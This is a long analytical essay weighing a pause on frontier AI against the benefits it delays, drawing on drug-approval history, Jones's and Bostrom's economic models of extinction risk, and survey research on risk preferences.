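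COVID-19 vaccines provide evidence for both sides of this argument. Mulligan notes that Moderna finalised its vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020 and had made a first batch for trials by 7 February. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. This was extraordinarily quick and fits Amodei's view that a very effective product can get through trials fast. But designing the vaccine and making the batch took under a month, and most of the other ten months went on testing, manufacturing and approval, even with a $20 billion federal programme to speed them up. A better designer could have saved a few weeks at most. The trials could finish quickly because the disease was spreading fast. A treatment meant to make 50-year-olds live to 120 would take decades to test in the same way, unless regulators accepted an earlier sign that it worked.

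Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, a saving of 30%. AI could help more by picking better candidates. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients, and doubling that rate would double the number of new drugs without extra trials.

Bostrom thinks a rapid fall in deaths is unlikely before the full deployment of superintelligence, because many treatments must go through long trials and then take more time to reach enough people worldwide. If death rates do change sharply around the time such systems become possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise, for instance because weaker AI helps someone make a bioweapon. Yet his models have death rates drop as soon as superintelligence is successfully launched. Running trials and building factories would still take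 time after that date, unless superintelligence made most of the testing unnecessary. A patient with a year to live might therefore die before the treatment arrived, even without a pause.

Gieringer's figures allow a rough test of the forecast. If 27 years of drug research prevented 5% to 11% of deaths, then 50 to 100 years of progress at the same pace would prevent between about 10% and 40%. This extrapolation is crude because it leaves out surgery and public health, and because a cure for ageing would not fit any past trend. Still, someone could accept Amodei's speed-up in full and expect far less than the near-total elimination of deaths in Bostrom's models, if they doubt that a century of ordinary biology would have solved ageing.

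### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Trial results for AI-designed drugs are promising so far, but the trials are small. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a trial of 71 patients in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had only about 18 people, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug extends life.

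Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from another company, is further along. Chemists designed it with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. In a trial of 259 patients, symptoms fell by at least 75% in about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses, compared with 6% of those on a placebo. In December 2025, Takeda announced that two larger trials had also succeeded. Psoriasis rarely kills anyone, so a death toll would capture little of this benefit.

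Drugs found with AI have also failed in trials. Recursion, which uses AI to search images of cells for signs that a drug works, tested an existing compound on 62 patients with a disease of the blood vessels in the brain. Early scans looked encouraging, but longer follow-up did not confirm those results, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025. We can't estimate from these trials what share of deaths AI will prevent, but they show that drugs found with AI still have to pass the same slow tests as any other drug.

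### More code, but fewer finished products

Something similar seems to be happening to income. Software provides useful evidence because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it. An estimate of the income lost to a pause would be six times as high if it were based on the amount of code written instead of releases, and even releases may overstate the gain if few people want the extra programs. However, the data may not include software that companies write for their own use, and new products can take years to find customers.

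The income lost to a delay can be estimated the same way as the lives lost. If AI would eventually make the world 10% richer, postponing the whole process by a year costs about 10% of one year's income.

### What a pause on frontier training would delay

The drugs now in trials and the extra software come from existing AI, which would stay in use under a halt on training larger general-purpose models, of the kind Hendrycks proposed. Insilico could keep testing rentosertib and design new drugs with its specialised tools, and programmers could keep their coding assistants. These successes therefore count towards Q, while B includes only what more capable models would add, for which there is no direct evidence.

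Existing tools could also do much more good than they do now. Gieringer cites a survey from the early 1960s in which only 12% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, years after the first effective drugs had appeared. After a public campaign in the early 1970s, surveys found that 45% or more had it under control. The drugs had improved, but much of the gain came from doctors and patients finally using them. Hospitals could similarly use a pause to adopt the AI that already exists.

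If AI will eventually prevent 10% of deaths, and existing and specialised models can account for 4 points of that, a one-year frontier pause delays only the other 6 points. That delay would lead to about 3.7 million preventable deaths, compared with 6.2 million if all AI development stopped. The split is a guess, and a supporter of rapid development could reasonably attribute almost all of the benefit to frontier models. Amodei's forecast, for example, depends on AI that can plan and run research by itself. Specialised tools may also use methods that companies first develop for general models, so a long pause could eventually slow them down.

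### What drug approval leaves out

The approval studies give good reason to take forgone benefits seriously. Peltzman found that the 1962 law blocked good drugs along with bad ones, and a pause could likewise block beneficial AI along with harmful AI. But drugs are a poor guide to the size of L, the catastrophic loss. Even on the highest estimate, Vioxx killed about 62,000 people. A fatal AI would kill 8 billion, more than 100,000 times as many, and we can't work out how likely that is from an average over past approvals. Peltzman himself called his analysis "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs", and advanced AI could be either.

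Regulators can also recover from a bad approval. Merck took Vioxx off the market after five years. The FDA learned of thalidomide's dangers from West Germany, where doctors noticed the birth defects while the American application was still pending. Gieringer thinks the United States escaped largely by luck, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the danger. He argues that if every country had been as slow as the United States, the disaster might have happened there instead. Early use of AI systems abroad could likewise expose faults that a cautious country would otherwise miss. But countries can learn from such faults only if the damage is limited, which it would not be if the first superintelligence killed everyone.

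Gieringer proposes letting patients take unapproved drugs after being warned of the risks. The sick could then gamble on a new treatment while cautious people waited for more evidence. But superintelligence would expose people who would rather wait to the same danger as people desperate for a cure.

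## Economic models of whether a limited gain can outweigh extinction

Economists have built models to assess whether the benefits of superintelligence would be worth a risk of extinction, since nobody can work this out from past drug approvals. The models put values on success, the status quo and disaster, and their results depend heavily on whether those values have an upper limit.

If the value of an outcome has a ceiling, which economists call bounded utility, minimax regret can favour building advanced AI only when life without it is less than halfway from disaster to the best possible outcome. For example, if disaster is 0, the ceiling is 100 and the status quo is 60, success can add at most 40, however rich the AI makes everyone, while disaster takes away 60. Without a ceiling, a large enough gain outweighs any fixed loss, so someone who expects limitless benefits should build at almost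 any risk.

### Why infinite wealth adds so little

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this idea to income. Jones circulated his model in 2023, and a journal published a later version as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). A person who consumes an amount c in a year has a utility of

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where γ is the curvature over income, meaning how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c rises, so utility approaches ū without ever passing it. With γ at 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c.

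Jones sets the utility of death at zero and estimates the ceiling ū from how much people value staying alive. The usual American figure is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with forty years left, or $250,000 per year of life. That is roughly six times the $40,000 an average American consumes in a year. With average consumption set to c = 1, utility today is 6, measured in years of current consumption valued at its marginal utility. If γ is 2, the ceiling must be 7. Doubling everyone's consumption then raises utility to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, and infinite wealth raises it to 7, while extinction lowers it to 0.

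The forgone benefit B is therefore at most 1, and the catastrophic loss L is 6. The risk cutoff is one in seven, and minimax regret favours pausing. For B to exceed L, people would have to value a year of life at less than what they consume in it, which makes little sense because people have to be alive to consume anything.

A different curvature can change this. Infinite wealth adds 1/(γ − 1), which is more than 6 only if γ is below about 1.17. It adds only half a unit with γ at 3, for a ceiling of 6.5, but 100 units with γ at 1.01, for a ceiling of 106. With γ at 1 or less there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, which is weak evidence about γ, but much of economics also assumes a value above 1.

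Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, reports that the economist Philip Trammell doubts the ceiling is fixed. Trammell points out that an infinitely rich person today can buy medicines and machines that no fortune could have bought a thousand years ago. New products may therefore raise ū over time. But they would have to raise it from 7 to more than 12 to matter here, and products that people would have invented without advanced AI raise the status quo as well.

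Jones expects poorer people to accept more risk, because extra money matters more to them. By his formula with γ at 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the American average has a utility of 3, so infinite wealth would add 4 and extinction would subtract 3. For anyone living on less than about $11,400 a year, which includes most people in the world, minimax regret would favour building advanced AI.

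But the formula gives implausible results at low incomes. Utility turns negative below about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, which would mean that billions of people are better off dead. With γ at 3, this happens below about $11,100. Poor people may well be more willing to gamble, but a curve fitted to the value Americans place on their lives cannot show how much more.

In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may also tolerate more risk than most people do.

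### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simplest version of Jones's model, the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to leave it on. Jones admits that he made up the 1%. Another year is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v(c),

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v(c) is the value of a year of life, in years of consumption. At today's incomes the right-hand side is 1% times 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% growth, so the planner turns the AI on. A year of life becomes worth more as people get richer, and once it is worth ten years of consumption the planner turns the AI off.

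With γ at 2, that point comes after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%. With γ at 1, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that the AI stays on for forty years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side starts at 12% and the planner never turns the AI on, even with γ at 1. The result is therefore very sensitive to the yearly risk, which is a made-up number.

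This version also assumes that growth stops permanently when the AI is shut down. When Houlden allowed for ordinary growth of 2% a year after the shutdown, the best running time with γ at 1.01 fell from 37 years to 15, because the planner has less reason to gamble if people will get richer anyway.

### Jones's risk cutoffs

Another version of the model fits the regret table better. The planner either deploys the AI permanently or never does, and all the extinction risk comes at deployment. Each payoff counts the utility of everyone alive in all future years, giving later years less weight. Since disaster is worth zero, the risk cutoff B/(B + L) becomes 1 − Q/S. The cutoff is above 50% only if success (S) is worth more than twice the status quo (Q).

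Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the mortality hazard is 1% a year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones also discounts later utility by 1% a year, net of births. Together, mortality and discounting reduce the weight of each successive year by 2%, so one unit of utility a year forever is worth 1/0.02, or 50. With γ at 2, the ceiling on utility is 7 a year, so a world permanently at the ceiling is worth 7 × 50 = 350 for each person alive at the start. The status quo is worth 325, which is 25 less, because consumption takes time to grow. Growth of 10% a year cuts the shortfall to about 8.

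| Outcome, with γ = 2 | Payoff | Forgone benefit B | Catastrophic loss L | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 325 | | | |
| AI with 10% growth | 341.7 | 16.7 | 325 | 4.9% |
| AI with infinite consumption | 350 | 25 | 325 | 7.1% |
| AI with 10% growth and half the mortality | 458 | 133 | 325 | 29.0% |
| AI with infinite consumption and half the mortality | 466.7 | 141.7 | 325 | 30.4% |

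The cutoff for infinite consumption is half the earlier 14% because the status quo now improves by itself. Jones told SIEPR that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity", meaning the point at which growth becomes infinite. This is nearly true when γ is 2 but far from true when γ is 1.01, because people with the lower γ have much more to gain from extreme wealth.

The next table gives Jones's cutoffs for three curvatures and the choice under minimax regret, which is to build when the cutoff is above 50%.

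| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0%, pause | 57.2%, build | 93.4%, build | 95.1%, build |
| 2 | 4.9%, pause | 29.0%, pause | 7.1%, pause | 30.4%, pause |
| 3 | 1.9%, pause | 26.5%, pause | 2.6%, pause | 26.9%, pause |

Under minimax regret, building is the better choice in only three of the twelve cases, all with γ close to 1. An authority that trusted an estimate of 10% risk and maximised expected value would build in eight, including every case in which AI halves mortality. The choice of decision rule therefore matters as much as the choice of model. Minimax regret rules out building on the payoffs behind Jones's 29%, so anyone who uses that figure to justify building has to defend a probability of extinction below 29%.

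### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

Halving mortality raises the cutoff far more than infinite wealth does. With γ at 2, halved mortality with no extra growth would give a cutoff of about 26%, while infinite wealth alone gives 7.1%. Extra income can raise utility from 6 units a year to at most 7, while each added year of life is worth 6 to 7 units. With half the mortality, the weight of each successive year shrinks by 1.5% instead of 2%, so one unit of utility every year is worth a total of 66.7 instead of 50. This increase applies to all 7 units. Jones describes mortality reductions and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change how many years people live.

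He gives a simpler example without discounting. Suppose the same number of people are born every year and every year of life is equally good. If AI doubles lifespans, total welfare doubles, and a planner who maximises the total would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction, the point at which B equals L. If people discount their own later years by 1%, doubling a life expectancy of 100 years makes a life worth only a third more, and the cutoff drops to 25%. Houlden uses this calculation to explain why so many of Jones's cutoffs for longer life lie near 25%.

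Discounting therefore also limits how much longer lives can raise the cutoff. With Jones's 1% discount rate and γ = 2, even infinite wealth and the end of all deaths would give a cutoff of only 54%. At a much lower discount rate, some of his cutoffs for longer life exceed 90%.

Some of the gain also comes from extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster, and his planner counts everyone's utility. Someone who cares only about people already alive would have to exclude that part of the gain.

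### What a disaster is worth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a later paper, supports Jones's more cautious results. It compares several futures in which an AI takes over most decisions. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with what they consider a realistic aversion to risk may prefer not to build such an AI if the risk of extinction cannot be eliminated. They find that only unbounded utility can overturn this result.

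They also consider disasters other than the immediate death of everyone. An AI might kill people only after years of prosperity, in which case D would be positive. If everyone had infinite wealth for twenty years before dying, then in Jones's model with γ at 2, D would be about 115 instead of 0, L would fall from 325 to 210, and the cutoff for infinite wealth would rise from 7.1% to 10.7%. But if people survived under an AI in conditions worse than death, D would be negative and the cutoff would fall.

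Jones concludes that spending money to reduce the risk is worthwhile, as do Growiec and Prettner. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. A choice limited to building now or never building leaves out this option. Minimax regret ignores the probabilities of the states it compares, so it can count the benefit of such spending only if the table includes states in which safety work turns a fatal AI into a safe one.

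### Bostrom's 40 years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a model that leaves income out and simply counts years. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, everyone's mortality hazard would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

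(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

In the regret table, success (S) gives 1,400 years, the status quo (Q) 40 and disaster (D) 0, so the status quo is less than 3% of the way from disaster to success. The largest possible regret is 1,360 years (B) from not building and 40 years (L) from building, so minimax regret favours building by a wide margin.

The margin comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the cutoff would be 33% and minimax regret would favour pausing. The two regrets are equal at 80 years. Bostrom's general cutoff also accounts for quality of life. It is 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the mortality hazards and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after superintelligence. If people had 60 years and each was twice as good as a year now, the cutoff would be 67% and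 minimax regret would again favour building.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill healthy 20-year-olds. The figure is conservative only for someone who already expects AI to stop ageing. In his paper, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls this only "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

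Most of the difference between Bostrom's 97% and Jones's 29% comes from their assumptions about how long people live with and without AI. Jones assumes that AI doubles a life expectancy of 100 years, while Bostrom assumes that it multiplies 40 remaining years by 35. The table shows the results of Jones's formula for various lifespans, with γ held at 2, AI growth at 10% and his discount rate at 1%.

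| Remaining years without AI | Remaining years with AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 200 | 29% |
| 40 | 40 | 5.6% |
| 40 | 80 | 40% |
| 40 | 113 | 50% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 72% |

With Bostrom's lifespans, even a planner who puts a low ceiling on the value of income would build advanced AI under minimax regret. With the doubling of the human lifespan that Amodei predicted, that planner would be almost indifferent between building and not building. If a lifespan of 73 years became 146, the average living person would have about 113 years left.

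Bostrom's simple model also assumes that 1,400 more years of life are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40 more years. He doubts that most people feel this way, since few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. His later models therefore include a curvature over years of life, which is separate from Jones's curvature over income. With a curvature of 0.26, a value he takes from health economics, the cutoff in the simple model falls only from 97% to 93%. The curvature would have to exceed about 0.8 for minimax regret to favour pausing.

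A stricter view is that a life of about seventy years is complete, which Bostrom compares to a full cup, and that more years add little. If so, longer life would add little to the case for taking the risk, which would rest mainly on better health and greater comfort. Bostrom rejects this view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, so people may be content with seventy years only because the years after that are often bad. His explanation is plausible, but nobody has lived for several healthy centuries, so there is no direct evidence on whether the later ones would be as good.

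### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could be interpreted more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. A reader objected that a horrifying bargain would then count as an improvement under the simple model. If a superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years, average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40.

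The reader also argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the certain bargain, because it has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive, while the bargain leaves 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should then prefer the certain killing, which nearly everyone finds monstrous.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, given its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, and that it was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The model ignores how years of life are distributed and whether extra years lose value, so he goes on to more complicated models. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were the same. And a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance can still end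 in extreme inequality, with a few people living for centuries because the rest died.

His answer is fair within the model, because the gamble exposes everyone to the same fate and nobody gains from a neighbour's death. But if distribution matters enough to make the certain bargain wrong, a higher average life expectancy isn't enough reason for a public authority to launch superintelligence. The 97% is best read as a narrow result about self-interest. It is the most risk an average person could take and still expect to live longer.

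### Is a 10% chance of extinction like losing 10% of people?

Jones's cutoffs assume the same equivalence. He acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel the two are very different, and he says accounting for this could lower his cutoffs.

In his model, total welfare is proportional to the number of people alive at the start, so if a tenth of them die, every later generation is also a tenth smaller. Real populations can recover from such a loss. At a growth rate of 1% a year, the survivors would replace the missing tenth in about eleven years, but extinction would leave no survivors. In a separate paper on why people discount the future, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that having children can partly or fully offset the risk of individual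 deaths, depending on the assumptions, but the risk of human extinction always remains.

On a strict person-affecting view, the two risks do take away the same number of years of life, because people who would have been born later don't count. Even on this view, extinction would frustrate many living people's wish for their children, their language or their life's work to outlast them, in a way that their own deaths would not. If such concerns made extinction twice as bad as Jones assumes, his cutoff of 29% for AI that halves mortality would fall to 17%. Bostrom's cutoff would fall only from 97% to 94%, because the gain he assumes is 34 times the loss.

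### When success brings less than the full gain

Jones and Bostrom both assume that if AI doesn't kill everyone, it delivers its benefits at once and to everybody. But a safe AI might speed up research without curing ageing, or its owners might keep most of the income.

How gains are distributed matters a great deal when extra income quickly loses its value. Suppose that one person in ten became infinitely rich and everyone else stayed at today's American average. In the simple calculation with γ at 2, the average gain would fall from 1 to 0.1, while the loss from extinction would stay at 6 per person. The cutoff would therefore drop from 14% to 1.6%.

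Halving B has the same effect on the cutoff as doubling L. If an AI that survived the initial risk delivered half the expected gain on average, Jones's 29% would again become 17%. Bostrom's cutoff stays high even when the gain is much smaller than expected. If success delivers a tenth of the extra years he assumes, the cutoff is still 77%, and B exceeds L as long as success delivers more than about 3% of them. Only very strong doubts about whether AI will cure ageing would therefore make much difference to his simple model.

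Minimax regret handles this uncertainty badly if the table lists a disappointing AI as a separate state. Suppose a third column represents an AI that is safe but gives people 41 years instead of 1,400. Pausing has a regret of only 1 year there. But its largest regret is still the 1,360 years lost in the column where ageing ends, so the authority builds the AI even if it considers that column extremely unlikely.

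## Surveys and experiments on the risks people accept for longer or richer lives

With Bostrom's lifespan figures, minimax regret favours building advanced AI if a person would swap 40 certain years of life for a coin toss between 1,400 years and immediate death. Whether that is a good swap depends on how much people value the later years.

Suppose the value of t years is t^(1−γ), where γ here means the curvature over years of life, not income. The person accepts the coin toss if

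½ × 1,400^(1−γ) > 40^(1−γ), or 35^(1−γ) > 2.

This holds as long as γ is below the earlier threshold of about 0.8 and people do not also discount later years. With Bostrom's γ of 0.26, the toss is worth as much as 550 guaranteed years, so it is easy to accept.

Bostrom's remark that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years is weaker evidence of caution than it seems, because anyone with a γ even slightly above zero would refuse that bet. With γ at 0.26, someone with 40 years left would refuse the coin toss if winning gave them 80 years in total, but accept it if winning gave them 103. The table shows how the result changes with the prize.

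| Years left if AI succeeds, instead of 40 | Risk cutoff with γ = 0.26 | γ at which the cutoff falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 0 |
| 113 | 54% | 0.33 |
| 200 | 70% | 0.57 |
| 400 | 82% | 0.70 |
| 1,400 | 93% | 0.81 |

In the second row, where the human lifespan doubles, a γ of 0.26 favours building and a γ of 0.35 favours pausing. Both values are within the range researchers have measured. If AI stops ageing altogether, γ would have to be more than twice the highest of those estimates to favour pausing.

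### Gambles and trades

The standard gamble is one of the two main ways health economists measure these preferences. A researcher offers a person a choice between a certain outcome and a treatment that either works or kills them at once, then adjusts the offer until the person finds the two options equally good. The highest risk of death the person accepts is their risk cutoff, as in the AI table.

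Bleichrodt and Pinto's *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility* describes a study that asked men with testicular cancer about such a gamble. The typical patient valued four certain years in good health the same as a gamble with equal chances of ten years and death, which implies a γ of about 0.24.

The other method, the time trade-off, involves no risk. Someone who faces ten years with a chronic illness says how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is eight, researchers usually conclude that a year with the illness is worth 0.8 of a healthy one. But if the person values later years less than earlier ones, the last two of ten healthy years hold less than a fifth of their total value, and 0.8 is too low.

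The two methods should agree, but Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, note that they typically give different values for the same state of health. One reason is that people don't treat probabilities as expected value requires. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, compared five ways of measuring preferences with gambles and found clear violations of the theory.

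The cancer patients' answer could therefore have another explanation. They may have valued every year equally but treated a 50% chance as though it were 40%, which would make the gamble worth four certain years, because 40% of ten is four. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) supports this explanation. It found that people value each extra year almost equally and that they are cautious about gains because they are pessimistic about probabilities. Which explanation is right hardly matters for Bostrom's coin toss, because someone who valued every year equally but treated the 50% chance as 40% would still think the toss worth 560 years.

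All of this evidence is about length of life. For richer lives, the one-in-three risk of extinction that Jones mentioned to SIEPR comes from his model, not from a survey. It is the risk that people in the model would accept if their utility had a particular curvature over income.

### Where the 0.26 comes from

Bostrom calls 0.26 a typical value and does not tie it to a single study. However, it matches the average result in Bleichrodt and Pinto's first experiment, which he cites. They interviewed 51 economics students in Barcelona, using questions designed to keep pessimism about probabilities from distorting the results.

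Each student imagined having either disease A or disease B, with equal probability, and chose between two treatments before knowing which. The first treatment gave 55 years of life with disease A and none with disease B. The second gave 45 years with A and some number of years with B, which the student adjusted until the treatments seemed equally good. The typical answer was 2.3 years, so gaining 2.3 years with B made up for losing ten years with A. In the next round, the first treatment gave 2.3 years with B instead of none, and the student again adjusted the second treatment to make up for the same loss. Over six rounds, the typical answers were 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years.

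The gaps between these answers grow. The first 2.3 years were worth as much to the typical student as the 5.3 years between 17.3 and 22.6. About 59% of the students valued later years less, while 27% valued all years about equally. Power curves fitted to each student's answers had an average exponent of 0.74, which gives a γ of 0.26.

The students were told to assume good health throughout, and Bleichrodt and Pinto think it unlikely that they valued later years less because they expected to be ill in old age anyway. If that were the reason, the value of later years should have fallen less sharply in a second experiment, where 32 other students considered years with back pain or migraine, since those years were already unhealthy, but it fell about as much.

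### Stretching 23 years to 1,400

The students' answers go up to only about 23 years. Bostrom considers a span some sixty times longer, so he has to assume that the same curve continues that far.

Bleichrodt and Pinto also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the answers about as well as the power curve did. Over the first 23 years, the two curves differ by at most about four points on a 100-point scale. But the exponential curve has a ceiling, so if it continued past 23 years, 40 years would already be worth about 84% as much as living forever, and the cutoff would be about 16% however long the AI let people live. The power curve gives a cutoff of 93%. An authority could therefore accept all the students' answers and still not know whether to build or pause.

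Bostrom tests an exponential curve and gets launch dates broadly similar to those from the power curve. He chooses its steepness so that it implies as much caution as the power curve for a prize as large as the one he expects from AI, rather than fitting it to anyone's answers. This curve is much flatter than the one the students' answers suggest, although the two are not strictly comparable because he has already discounted later years.

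A larger study gives better support to the power curve. Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, surveyed nearly 1,300 people in Spain. One group made time trade-offs for a range of health problems lasting ten years. The researchers used these answers to predict how a second group would trade time in good health against the same problems lasting a year. When they predicted by assuming that every year is worth the same, they got acceptable results for seven of 41 health problems, compared with about ten using an exponential curve and 32 using a power curve. The best exponent was 0.65, which gives a γ of 0.35 and a cutoff of 90% on Bostrom's lifespans. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, an online survey of 5,367 people, also supports a power curve.

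This is decent evidence for how people value the next ten years. It can't rule out a ceiling at 150 or 500 years, because a curve can follow a power law for decades and then flatten.

Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues also point out that a time trade-off involves no risk, so a dislike of gambling cannot explain the curvature they measured. The curvature must come from impatience or from each extra year adding less to an already long life, and their data cannot separate the two. Bostrom combines a γ of 0.26 with a separate discount for later years in most of his models, so he may be counting impatience twice, which would make those models too cautious.

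### What very old patients would give up

Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients when he rejects the view that seventy years make a complete life. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, used a time trade-off to ask 414 patients how much of a year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. On average, the patients thought a year in their current health was as good as 9.7 months in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. The relatives and others who spoke for the patients expected them to give up more time than they would. Survivors who were asked again a year later were even less willing to trade.

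These patients clearly did not regard their lives as complete. But they were asked about keeping months they already expected to have, and wanting to keep those is very different from wanting another thousand years. The study also included only patients well enough to be interviewed and to understand the task, so it may have missed some of those who least wanted to go on living.

The same answers weaken another part of Bostrom's case. Many of his models assume that a year after superintelligence would be twice as good as a year now. If 9.7 healthy months are worth twelve months in a hospital patient's usual condition, perfect health makes a year only about 24% better. Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010), in *Trading years for perfect health*, found that a national sample of older Americans equated ten years in imperfect health with 6.9 in perfect health, which makes a year in perfect health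 about 46% better. The rest of the doubling would have to come from wealth, company or new kinds of experience, which these studies did not measure.

### Harm from a vaccine and harm from a disease

A person could value long life highly and still oppose building AI because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Psychologists call this tendency omission bias, and experiments can measure its strength.

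The best-known experiments concern vaccines. *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000, but most people's limit was well below 9. A parent who stops at 5 treats a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from flu. In an earlier example, the same doubling was enough to switch the minimax regret choice from building AI to pausing.

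Ritov and Baron then told people that the vaccine was dangerous only to children in a certain risk group, and that no test could show who was in it. The overall death rate stayed the same, but people became still more reluctant to vaccinate. When the hidden risk group was instead children vulnerable to the flu, people's willingness to vaccinate didn't change. Uncertainty about who would die made people less willing to act, but not less willing to wait. People might similarly be more troubled by not knowing whether an AI is fatal than by not knowing which patients a pause would leave without a cure.

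Omission bias also appears in real decisions. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues found it among parents deciding whether to vaccinate their children against whooping cough, though they surveyed only readers of one magazine, which had published articles on both sides of the issue. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults who showed more omission bias in imaginary cases were also less likely to take a free flu vaccine.

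In one version of a related experiment on moral judgment, a man stands to gain if his rival eats a salad dressing that will make the rival ill. He either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while the rival picks it himself. Ten of 33 participants thought it worse to recommend the dressing and none thought it worse to keep quiet, so most saw no difference. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, a record of replications, lists a successful 2020 repeat of the experiment with 313 participants. The repeat tested judgments of blame but not the vaccine question.

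Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubt that the vaccine studies show either an omission or a bias. One reason is that a parent may name a low limit because they suspect the vaccine is more dangerous than the researcher claims. Such a parent would be guarding against bad information and might not think a death from the vaccine is worse.

A compulsory pause on AI is an act, as building AI is, so a survey could probably get different answers depending on whether it described the pause as "not building" the AI or as "shutting down" research that might cure cancer.

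### How bad extinction seems

Jones's cutoffs give extinction no extra weight for leaving no survivors, and at first most people don't seem to either. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, asking participants to compare a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people but lets humanity recover, and one that kills everyone. Participants wanted to prevent extinction but generally did not think it was uniquely bad compared with the catastrophe that left survivors.

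In a study by Schubert and colleagues, more participants thought extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, or when extinction would mean losing a very good future. The researchers conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths.

People's first reactions are therefore closer to Jones's assumption than one might expect, but they are an unreliable basis for setting L, the catastrophic loss, because adding one sentence to the question can change them. The finding about a very good future can be used to argue against a permanent pause as well as against risking extinction. Supporters of AI promise such a future, and a permanent pause might give it up just as extinction would, though a temporary pause would not.

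### Polls on slowing AI

Americans mostly tell pollsters that they want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. Only some of the polls mention any downside.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. About 64% said companies should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. These options did not mention the benefits people would miss by waiting.

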